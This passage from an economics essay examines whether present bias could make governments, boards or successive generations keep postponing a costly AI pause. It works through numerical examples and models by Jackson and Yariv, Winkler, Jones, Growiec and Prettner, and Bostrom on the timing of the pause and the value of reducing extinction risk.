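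The standing example shows why a single late fee may not be enough. Suppose that the naive agent must pay a fee of 1.9 when it takes the precaution, unless it does so in the first year. Waiting is then worth slightly less than acting, so the agent acts at once. But if it misses the first year for some good reason, the fee is the same however much longer it waits. It has also become part of the immediate cost, which makes the agent even keener to delay. To keep the agent from waiting in any year, the fee must go on rising:

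| When the agent acts | Fee due on the day | Fee due a year later |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 | 0 |
| Second year | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| Third year | 4.32 | 3.95 |
| Fourth year | 7.45 | 6.02 |

If the fee is due on the day the agent acts, it has to rise by more each year. If it is due a year later, it only needs to rise by about 2 a year, because the agent no longer counts it as an immediate cost. A fine of 1.5 for each year of delay would also work if it were due immediately, whether or not the agent ever acts.

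A very large penalty at the start would also stop procrastination, but it would punish people who have good reason to wait. Suppose the precaution would cost 20 this year and 10 next year. A time-consistent agent would wait, since acting now is worth 12.33 and acting next year is worth 21.66. A penalty that starts low would still let the agent wait, while a penalty of 10 would make it act this year, which is too early. Gradual penalties also give people a reason to continue after a failed attempt. The students in New York lost that reason when they missed a deadline.

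All of this requires someone other than the procrastinator to set and collect the penalty. A city can fine its motorists, but a government that is putting off its own precaution may have nobody above it to penalize the delay.

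## Can a government, a company or a society be present-biased?

A group can put off a costly task just as a present-biased person does, even if none of its members is present-biased. This can happen because each generation favours itself over later ones, or because members who discount the future at different rates have to agree on one plan. The people in charge may also be present-biased. The cause matters because foresight leads some of these groups to act, while others keep delaying despite it.

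### Generations that favour themselves

In Phelps and Pollak's original model, a generation with a β below 1 favours itself over its successors, but applies only the ordinary discounting in δ between those successors. Suppose β = 0.8, δ = 1, and any generation can give up 10 so that the next one gains 12. The first generation would like the fifth to do this, because it values the exchange at 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 1.6. The fifth generation values it at 0.8 × 12 − 10 = −0.4, so it declines and hopes the sixth will do it.

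Different people decide each time in this example, so nobody's willpower lapses. β measures how much they favour themselves over later generations, so the reason for overruling them is fairness to those generations rather than a person's own calmer judgement.

The generational β discounts only what happens to other people. If an AI pause made the world safer within ten years, most of the people who lost income from it would also enjoy the safety, so this β would not apply to them. It would apply if the benefits went mainly to people not yet born. It might also apply to directors or ministers who care most about what happens while they are in post.

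A society with a β below 1 may still care a lot about the distant future. Karp (2004), in *Global Warming and Hyperbolic Discounting*, points out that at moderate constant discount rates, even large damage in the far future hardly affects decisions today. With δ = 0.97 and no present bias, damage a hundred years away has a weight of 0.05. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, its weight is 0.29. The second society cares more about the damage, but each generation would prefer the next one to pay to prevent it.

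### Members who discount at different rates

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that a group can be time-inconsistent even if every member is time-consistent. In their example, a couple choose whatever gives them the largest total utility. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They can each have 10 units of utility on one day or 15 the next.

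- **If the choice is between today and tomorrow,** they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, and choose today.
- **If the choice is between tomorrow and the day after,** they compare 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, and choose the day after.

When tomorrow comes, the first comparison applies again and they change their minds. Patience largely decides the couple's plans for later dates because Constantine cares so little about them, but the two have equal influence over today. Jackson and Yariv prove that a group which adds up its members' utilities is always present-biased if the members have the same tastes but different discount factors. The bias fades more gradually than in the β, δ formula. The couple's joint discount factor is 0.65 for the first day, 0.68 for the second and 0.72 for the third, and keeps rising towards 0.8.

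The same thing can happen with a costly precaution. Suppose two board members have yearly discount factors of 0.97 and 0.90, and a precaution costs each of them 15 and then yields each of them 1 a year. The patient member wants to take it at once. The impatient member values the benefits at only 9, so never wants to take it.

| When they take the precaution | Value to the patient member | Value to the impatient member | Total |
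|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 17.33 | −6.00 | 11.33 |
| In one year | 16.81 | −5.40 | 11.41 |
| In two years | 16.31 | −4.86 | 11.45 |
| In five years | 14.88 | −3.54 | 11.34 |
| In six years | 14.44 | −3.19 | 11.25 |

Waiting two years leaves the patient member 1.02 worse off and the impatient member 1.14 better off, so delay is a good compromise. Two years later, another two-year delay is just as good a compromise. If the board believes each time that it will act after the delay, it never takes the precaution, although by its own measure acting now is worth 11.33 more than never acting.

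How much this matters depends on how far the members disagree. This board delays indefinitely if the cost to each member is between about 14.4 and 20.7, a much narrower range than the 3.5 to 25.9 for a naive person with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97. If the impatient member's discount factor were 0.95, the range would be only 24.0 to 25.7.

Jackson and Yariv prove that combining the members' preferences in some other way does not avoid the problem. Suppose that members have different discount factors, and that the group ranks complete plans by a smooth utility function that never overrides a unanimous preference. The group can then be time-consistent only if it follows the preferences of a single member, or of members who share one discount factor.

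A planner who uses the average discount factor, for example, can reject a proposal that every member favours. Suppose one member cares only about the current period (δ = 0) and another cares equally about every period (δ = 1). A proposal gives each of them 1 more now, 6 less in the next period and 6 more in the one after. Both favour it, since the first gains 1 now and the second gains 1 overall. The planner, using the average discount factor of ½, calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it.

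Majority voting has a different problem. If there is a third member whose discount factor is ½, and a second proposal that gives everyone 2 more now, 6 less in the next period and 3 more in the period after that, majority preferences form a cycle. The members with factors of 0 and 1 prefer the first proposal to no change, those with factors of 0 and ½ prefer the second proposal to the first, and those with factors of ½ and 1 prefer no change to the second proposal. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the votes.

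Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others who discount differently. Sixty participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices that set the payments of three other people. The researchers gave these people discount factors by reducing the value of later payments, so nobody actually had to wait. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 whatever the participant chose:

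| | Earlier option | Later option |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 105 and 105 | 32 and 144 |
| Same choice, one period later | 21 and 95 | 6 and 130 |

The earlier option has the larger total in the original choice, but the later option does after the delay. More than a third of participants switched from the earlier option to the later one. Across all such pairs, three quarters of participants were present-biased and only one participant was time-consistent. About a third of participants chose as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also disliked inequality.

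Participants' choices affected only other people, so the experiment separates the effect of combining preferences from the participants' own impatience. But real board members defend their own interests, and nobody in the experiment had to revisit a decision they had put off. The results show that people rank plans inconsistently when they weigh others' interests, but they don't show that groups keep postponing things.

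### Leaders and voters who are present-biased

A group may also be present-biased because its leaders are. The estimates of β in the previous section come from students and online volunteers doing dull work, so applying them to ministers and chief executives involves some guesswork.

Those estimates also concern costs that people feel immediately. A minister who announced a pause might face angry companies that afternoon, but the lost growth would be spread over years and across the whole population. The minister's own present bias would therefore apply mainly to the unpleasantness of the announcement. Even a weak bias could matter, because a minister can announce a pause on almost any day, and frequent chances to act make a naive person's delay worse.

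Politicians may also act on their voters' present bias. In *Hyperbolic Discounting of Public Goods*, Viscusi and Huber gave a nationally representative panel of 2,914 people five choices each between environmental policies. The respondents were very impatient for immediate improvements and much less so for later ones. This is evidence that people are present-biased about public benefits, but it does not show how they feel about public costs they would bear immediately.

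Jackson and Yariv's result suggests further caution, because a researcher who averages the choices of patient and impatient people may find present bias that none of them has. One of Viscusi and Huber's two statistical models allows tastes to differ between respondents, which makes this explanation of their result less likely but does not rule it out.

### Who holds the mistaken belief?

If a single leader makes the decision, a group can be naive in the same sense as a person. *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* describes a regulator who always plans to reduce the use of a renewable resource later and never does. If the stock is already close to the minimum it needs to survive, and grows back at a rate within a certain range, it collapses, which the regulator did not foresee.

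Successive generations make a mistake about other people, because each generation overestimates what its successors will be willing to give up. It could correct this by noticing that its predecessors expected the same of it.

On a divided board, the impatient member may agree to take the precaution "in two years" because they correctly expect the board to postpone it again. The board still behaves naively if the patient member believes the promise. To find out whether a group is naive, we would need to know what the people who want action expect when they agree to wait.

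If both board members foresaw the repeated postponements, they would compare acting now with the actual delay. They would accept a wait of five years but not six, so they would take the precaution within the first six years. Foresight helps this board much as it helps a present-biased person.

### Winkler's "Now or Never" model

Foresight does not help in a model by the economist Ralph Winkler, which is a close precedent for applying present bias to a public precaution. *Intertemporal efficiency and equity under hyperbolic preferences* (2004) contains the first version. In it, a society can replace a polluting industry with a clean one. Each period has a new generation, represented by one decision-maker who cares about its own generation's welfare and, to a lesser degree, about that of every later generation. Discount rates fall with distance in time, and the β, δ formula is one example.

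The polluting industry uses only labour, while the clean industry also needs special equipment. Building the equipment takes workers away from production now, and the equipment is ready only in the next period. Pollution does harm only in the period when the industry emits it.

Winkler asks when a generation that has inherited no clean equipment will build some. It compares the consumption it would lose, less the pollution it would avoid while workers are building, with the discounted benefits in all later periods. Suppose that β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97, that the equipment never wears out and that the time horizon is very long. The outcome then depends on how the cost of a unit of equipment compares with its benefit in one period:

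| Cost as a multiple of one period's benefit | What each generation wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25.9 | To build now | The first generation builds |
| 25.9 to 32.3 | Later generations to build | Nobody ever builds |
| Above 32.3 | Nobody to build | Nobody ever builds |

In the middle range, every later generation faces the same comparison as the first, but may have fewer periods in which to benefit. So if the first generation does not build, no later one does either.

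This resembles the standing example when the precaution costs 30 and even a sophisticated person never takes it. Winkler finds that naive and foresighted generations start building under the same condition, although they may build different amounts. In the published version, *Now or Never* (Winkler 2009), society eventually reaches a point where everyone wants further investment but nobody invests, and being aware of the problem helps only in the short run, if at all.

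At costs below 25.9, Winkler's naive generations do better than the naive person in the standing example, who also puts off a precaution that costs 10. They do better because each generation can build a little and leave the next free to build more, as long as some of the polluting industry remains. The person in the standing example can take the precaution only once, so taking it now means giving up the chance to take it next year.

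A binding agreement can help even when foresight cannot. Suppose four successive generations could each build one unit at a cost of 30. The first would lose 4.13 on its own unit but value the other three at 1.81, 1.76 and 1.70, so it would gain 1.14 overall and would join if it could be sure the others would follow. In one of Winkler's simulations, the first of 25 generations can force the others to follow its plan. It builds nothing itself and makes the second generation start, yet all 25 end up better off than if nobody had built. Winkler adds that such a plan does not always benefit every generation. He also objects that it lets one generation dictate to all the others, and doubts that the first generation could enforce it.

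The endless delay depends on the assumption that pollution does not accumulate. If it did, the harm would build up, and Winkler expects that society would eventually invest. He also suggests that his model could explain why the United States agreed in 1997 to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol but did not ratify it. This example illustrates the model but does not test it, because a later government might simply have had different views about climate policy.

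### Rules, budgets and memory

One objection to treating institutions as present-biased is that they have safeguards individuals lack. A government or company keeps records of its missed targets, employs forecasters and can set rules for itself. It can also borrow or budget for a large cost so that little of it falls in the current year.

These safeguards can help. A naive institution may learn from its record of broken plans and become more realistic about what it will do later. Spreading a cost over time leaves less of it to avoid today, and fixed decision dates leave fewer chances to delay.

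Records and forecasts help only if foresight would change the decision. They could get the two board members to act within six years, but Winkler's generations can foresee everything and still not invest. Rules can help even where foresight does not, but only if the people who want to delay cannot repeal them. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups in which several people's preferences count will either need a way to commit themselves or will keep reversing their decisions.

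A foresighted government can also influence later decisions without binding its successors. *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015) shows that policymakers with declining discount rates benefit from investing in infrastructure and technology that will affect what their successors choose. A government that expected its successors to put off an AI pause could, for example, fund research now to make a pause less costly. The research would also have an immediate cost and a delayed benefit, but its cost would probably be much smaller than that of a pause.

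## Are the costs of an AI pause immediate and its benefits delayed?

An AI pause would bring some losses immediately, but most of the growth and medical progress it might hold back would have come years later. Some of its benefits could also arrive early. Present bias can delay a pause only if the decision-maker faces an immediate net loss, and the size of that loss depends on who decides and what they halt.

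### How much of the cost has to be immediate?

Suppose that a pause has an immediate cost of k, later costs worth L and later benefits worth B, where L and B include ordinary discounting but not present bias. The agent values its options as follows:

- Pausing now is worth β(B − L) − k.
- Pausing next year is worth βδ(B − L − k).

If k is zero, β multiplies both B and L and cancels out, so the agent pauses at once whenever B is greater than L, as a time-consistent agent would. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same point about any task whose costs and rewards both lie in the future.

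If k is positive, a naive agent waits when

k(1 − βδ) > β(1 − δ)(B − L)

With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97, a present-biased agent waits if the immediate cost of a pause is more than about 11 per cent of B − L, the later benefits minus the later costs. If B − L is 100, the agent pauses at once when the immediate cost is 10 but keeps putting the pause off when it is 20. A time-consistent agent would pause at once in both cases. The rule assumes that the same pause would be just as useful next year, which may not be true of AI.

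### Sorting the costs and benefits by date

| | Soon after the pause begins | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Lost sales of models that are ready for release, cancelled orders for chips and buildings, lower share prices | Lost growth that would have compounded, later medical advances, lives those advances would have saved |
| Benefits | Savings on training, fewer accidents and less misuse involving new models | A lower risk of catastrophe, if researchers and governments use the time well |

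A pause leaves existing models in use. Customers keep their current services, and developers keep the revenue from them. Criminals can also keep misusing those models, so the early safety benefit is limited to preventing harm that newer models would have done.

When the costs arrive also depends on what the developer halts. If it holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training and loses sales immediately. If it halts training instead, it saves money now and loses sales later, when the next model would have come out. Salaries and long leases on data centres reduce the saving, but a halt to training may still cost the developer little in the first few months.

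Medical losses come later still. Even if a new model found a promising drug next month, patients would have to wait for clinical trials.

### What AI adds to the economy now

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had first estimated 3.4 per cent, and much of the revision came from new figures for software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). AI accounts for much of the growth in investment. The first estimate showed business investment rising at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent, with increases of 37.4 per cent in information processing equipment, 9.6 per cent in software and 7.5 per cent in research and development, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

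These figures overstate the immediate loss from a pause, because much of the equipment is imported. When an American company imports $1 billion of chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

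Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a Russian newspaper report, cites analysts who calculate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth. That figure can be misleading on its own, because the same equipment also counts as investment, so importing it did not make the economy smaller. If American companies stopped buying it, much of the immediate loss would fall on foreign manufacturers. Chinn notes that building data centres and power stations is different, because it creates more demand within the United States.

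Kommersant also cites an early 2026 forecast by Oxford Economics that AI investment would add 0.4 percentage points to American growth. Suppose that a pause removed all of this growth for a year and had no other immediate cost. By the 11 per cent rule, a naive government would still pause at once if the later benefits exceeded the later costs by more than about 3.7 per cent of a year's GDP.

Gains in other industries might also offset some of the immediate loss from a pause, though probably not at once. The National Memo commentary *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that AI is drawing resources away from other investment. Builders in some areas cannot find workers, and computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent.

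Housing could be one of them. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) says that data centres squeezed it out. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates instead. Both could be right if AI investment has helped push up interest rates, but The National Memo doubts that it has, while describing this as a common view.

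The immediate loss from a pause could be larger if it lowered share prices. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the first estimate, while total wages, after inflation, had risen by only 0.6 per cent over the year. The National Memo infers that richer households are spending their stock market gains. That spending could fall within months if share prices dropped.

### When should a planner stop AI?

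Whether the later benefits of a pause exceed its costs is a separate question from how present bias affects its timing. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a planner who chooses how many years to run advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by a proportion g but carries a risk r of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−rT).

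Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra consumption is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The planner should therefore run AI as long as

r × (value of a year of life) < g

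With g = 10 per cent and r = 1 per cent, another year brings a gain of 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6 per cent, so the planner continues. With r = 2 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12 per cent, so the planner stops at once.

If the planner continues, people get richer and value their lives more until, with r = 1 per cent, a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long this takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, but if γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so satisfaction approaches a ceiling. That ceiling is 7 on the scale where life today has a value of 6, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

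| Yearly risk of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Run AI for 40 years | Run AI for 4.5 years | Run AI for 2.4 years |
| 2% | Stop at once | Stop at once | Stop at once |

Running AI for 40 years would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner accepts a total chance of only 4 per cent. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the model, so the table shows how sensitive the decision is and is not a recommendation.

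Present bias does not affect these results. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then keep the same consumption forever. The gains and losses therefore have the same timing, so any discounting, including β, cancels out.

### What would a one-year pause have to achieve?

The planner in this model stops AI for good, but a pause is temporary. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while people can still make it safer. We can work out how much safer from a second version of his model, in which the planner either adopts AI or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With AI it grows by 10 per cent, but there is a single risk of extinction at the moment of adoption. The highest risk that the planner would accept is as follows:

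| | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only raises growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| AI also halves the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Medical progress makes a large difference because it saves lives, which do not lose value as people get richer. In the second row, AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, so each year of delay would mean five more deaths for every thousand people.

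If the actual risk is above these limits, the planner should not adopt AI until the risk falls. If it is below them, a pause has to reduce the risk by enough to justify the delay. Suppose the planner waits one year, during which consumption grows by 2 per cent, and then adopts AI. For the pause to be worthwhile, the risk must fall below these levels:

| Risk if the planner adopts AI now | Growth only, γ = 1 | Growth only, γ = 2 | Growth and a halved death rate, γ = 2 |
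|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 0.82% | 0.36% |
| 4% | 3.34% | 3.88% | 3.42% |

If γ were 2, a pause that cut the risk from 1 to 0.7 per cent would be worthwhile if AI only raised growth, but not if AI also halved the death rate. In the second case, a time-consistent planner would not pause, so a government that did the same would not be procrastinating.

In the model, with γ = 2 and growth as the only benefit of AI, a one-year pause costs each person about 65 per cent of a year's consumption in total. They lose less than 4 per cent during the year of the pause, when they are only beginning to fall behind. They lose the rest afterwards, because they reach every higher level of consumption later than they would have without the pause.

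In that first year, people also avoid the danger of adopting AI. If the risk is 1 per cent, avoiding it is worth about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, more than the growth they lose. The pause then has no net immediate cost, so present bias gives the planner no reason to put it off.

This result depends on the danger arriving as soon as people adopt AI. If the danger comes years later, the pause brings a small loss now and safety later, as the procrastination argument assumes. Even then, with β = 0.8, a naive planner who could start the same pause in any year would delay it only if its later benefits exceeded its later costs by less than about half a year's consumption per person. The lost growth alone is therefore unlikely to make a planner delay a clearly worthwhile pause. The model leaves out sudden falls in investment or share prices, which could add to the immediate cost.

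### How much is a lower risk worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000.

If the danger lies ten years ahead, people will have fewer years left to lose when it arrives. After allowing for this and for discounting, Jones values each percentage-point reduction in extinction risk at about 120 per cent of a year's GDP. A pause that cost 1 per cent of a year's GDP would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.008 percentage points. A pause that delayed an economic boom and cost 65 per cent of a year's GDP would have to reduce the risk by about 0.54 points. Both thresholds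 are based only on people alive today and would be lower if we also counted future generations.

In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the decade is 1 per cent. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

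Because nobody knows the true figures, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In 33.1 per cent of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, it would be zero if the risk were only 0.1 per cent, or if spending could remove at most a tenth of the risk. A government that believed a pause would be equally ineffective would have a good reason not to pause.

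Safety spending has an immediate cost and a delayed benefit, so present bias should affect it. If the planner in the main example discounted everything after the decade by a further factor β of 0.8, the best share would fall from 15.8 to about 13.4 per cent. Present bias reduces the spending but does not stop it, because the planner can choose any amount. A government that must either start a pause or put it off does not have this flexibility.

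Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion about AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They assume such AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. In their main case, with a discount rate of 3 per cent and γ = 1.5, a planner should develop it only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. Even with γ = 1, which makes extra wealth much more attractive, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

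The low limit of 0.28 per cent depends heavily on the value Growiec and Prettner place on life. Their results imply that a year of life in their main case is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 that Jones uses. If we use 6 and keep their other assumptions, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 16 per cent. Growiec and Prettner advise caution, since economists have little experience of applying these utility functions to human extinction.

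This difference could decide whether a pause is worthwhile. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Both figures are far above 0.28 per cent and below 16 per cent. Two time-consistent planners could therefore accept the same estimate and still disagree about whether to develop the technology.

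### Does the danger make people less patient?

People who fear extinction may care less about the future because they might not live to see it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a constant yearly risk of extinction acts like extra discounting. The risk of their own death adds less discounting for people who care about their descendants, because the descendants may live on to enjoy what they saved, but extinction would kill the descendants too.

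In the running example, a precaution yields 1 a year and δ = 0.97, so its benefits are worth 32.3. If people come to believe that the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year, their effective δ falls to 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.951, and the benefits are worth only 19.2 to them. A precaution that cost 25 would no longer be worthwhile. Someone who rejected it for this reason would not be procrastinating, because the belief lowers δ and leaves β unchanged.

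Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, except through measures that people believe would reduce the danger, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI. If a pause permanently removed the 2 per cent risk, it would raise the value of a future worth 1 a year from 19.2 to 32.3, a gain of 13.1 that would not exist without the risk.

The paradox is stronger when there are several dangers. If another 2 per cent risk remained regardless, removing the risk from AI would be worth only 5.6. Fear of extinction is therefore most likely to weaken support for a pause among people who doubt it would work, or who expect something else to destroy humanity anyway.

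### Who bears the costs when the decision is made?

A pause can have a large immediate cost for the people who decide whether to pause, which an estimate for the whole economy may not show. A developer with a finished model loses sales as soon as it holds back the release, and may lose customers to rivals if it pauses alone. Most of the safety benefits go to other people, so a pause may not be worthwhile for this developer even without present bias. A developer that has not yet started training its next model faces a smaller immediate loss.

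Investors may lose money on the day a pause is announced, even if the profits they expected were years away, because share prices reflect expected profits. A loss that spreads over many years for the economy can therefore be immediate for shareholders, including executives who own shares. But shareholders need not cut their spending that day, and the experiments on money described earlier found little or no present bias.

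For a government, the early costs of a pause are complaints from companies, lower tax revenue if share prices fall, and perhaps weaker growth figures. Political leaders pay attention to those figures. Rainey reports that when the first estimate of third-quarter growth came out, President Trump highlighted it to reporters. The main benefit of a pause would be a catastrophe that did not happen, so even a later government might get little credit for it.

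Construction workers on cancelled projects would lose income quickly, while people hoping for new treatments would lose more later. Poorer people might object more to the loss of growth. In the first version of Jones's model, with γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, a planner acting for the average American would stop AI immediately. Someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, so they would run AI for more than five years.

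These groups do not have an equal say. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and suggest that such people are unusually willing to accept existential risk. If so, they might reject a pause that most people would support, even if they had no present bias.

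## When would naive and sophisticated decision-makers pause AI?

A naive decision-maker may plan every year to pause AI the next year, until the cost is too large to accept. A sophisticated one with the same preferences may pause at once. Whether either makes a mistake depends on the best date for a pause, which may be well after today.

### A pause that costs more each year

Suppose a government can pause frontier AI development once, for one year, in any of the next four years. All the numbers are illustrative. The cost falls in the year of the pause and rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13 as the economy comes to depend on AI. The later benefit is 20 whichever year the government chooses, and after year 4 a pause is no longer possible. With β = ½ and δ = 1, a naive government sees its options as follows:

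| | Pausing now is worth | Best alternative, as seen now | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | ½ × 20 − 3 = 7 | ½ × (20 − 5) = 7.5 (year 2) | Waits |
| Year 2 | ½ × 20 − 5 = 5 | ½ × (20 − 8) = 6 (year 3) | Waits |
| Year 3 | ½ × 20 − 8 = 2 | ½ × (20 − 13) = 3.5 (year 4) | Waits |
| Year 4 | ½ × 20 − 13 = −3 | 0 (never) | Does not pause |

In each of the first three years, the government would rather pause at once than never, but it expects to do better by waiting a year. In year 4, its last chance to pause, it decides not to because half of 20 is less than 13. Even a pause in year 4 would have been worthwhile by the long-run standard, since 20 − 13 = 7.

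A time-consistent government pauses in year 1, when the benefit exceeds the cost by 17. A sophisticated government also pauses in year 1, but only because it foresees what would happen if it waited. It knows it would refuse to pause in year 4, so it would pause in year 3 rather than lose the chance. In year 2 it would wait for year 3, because waiting would be worth 6 and pausing only 5. Waiting in year 1 would therefore delay the pause until year 3, which is worth 6, while pausing at once is worth 7. This result depends on the numbers, and with β = 0.35 a sophisticated government would wait until year 2.

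The costs are the same as those of the missed films in the cinema example, but there the person had to write the report by the fourth Saturday. If some outside authority could force the government to pause by year 4, both present-biased governments would behave differently:

| | Free never to pause | Must pause by year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Sophisticated | Year 1 | Year 2 |
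| Naive | Never | Year 4 |

The obligation helps the naive government, even though that government incurs a loss of 13 instead of 3. The obligation makes the sophisticated government slower to pause, because it no longer risks losing the pause altogether.

A larger benefit would not make the naive government start any sooner. The benefit is the same in every year, so it cancels out when the government compares pausing now with pausing later. Its size matters only in year 4, the last chance to pause, when a benefit of more than 26 would lead the government to pause.

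### How strong must the bias be?

With these costs, as in the cinema example, a naive government would wait only if β is below 0.6. The experiments described earlier on unpleasant work estimated β at between about 0.7 and 0.99, so a government with a bias of that size would not delay.

A milder bias matters if the cost rises more slowly. Suppose that it still starts at 3 but then grows by a constant percentage:

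| Yearly rise in cost | A naive government waits if β is below | Cost in year 4 | Cost in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 5.2 | 22.3 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

But a slower rise also makes delay less harmful. With β = 0.8 and a yearly rise of 10 per cent, the government waits until year 4 and pauses at a cost of 4, so it loses only 1 by waiting. A mild bias prevents the pause altogether only if the chance to delay lasts much longer. With a yearly rise of 20 per cent, the same government would still pause if its last chance came in year 10, when the cost would be 15.5. If the last chance came in year 11 or later, it would never pause.

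The example also assumes that year 1 is the best time to pause. If safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, a later pause might achieve more, and a time-consistent government would wait for it.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developers should move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such AI could cure most of what kills them.

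His simplest calculation compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends on this enormous gain in lifespan. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

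Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk starts below this level, he would launch at once. The formula gives the following delays:

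| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay if it starts at 5% | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

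Ordinary impatience can lengthen the delay. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the delay grows from 0.7 to 2.6 years, because the extra centuries of life are worth less to them. But if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, impatience can shorten the delay.

The analysis so far assumes a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom expects the rate to jump once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore starts when AGI is ready and lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is even better to speed up earlier development to reach this stage sooner.

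"Procrastination on Costly Precautions" also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then a rule, such as launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, instead of a date. A government that follows such a rule may wait for a long time without procrastinating.

An early pause has risks. People might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered more. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. Work might also move to less careful developers or states. Bostrom lists these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

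### Criticisms of Bostrom's assumptions

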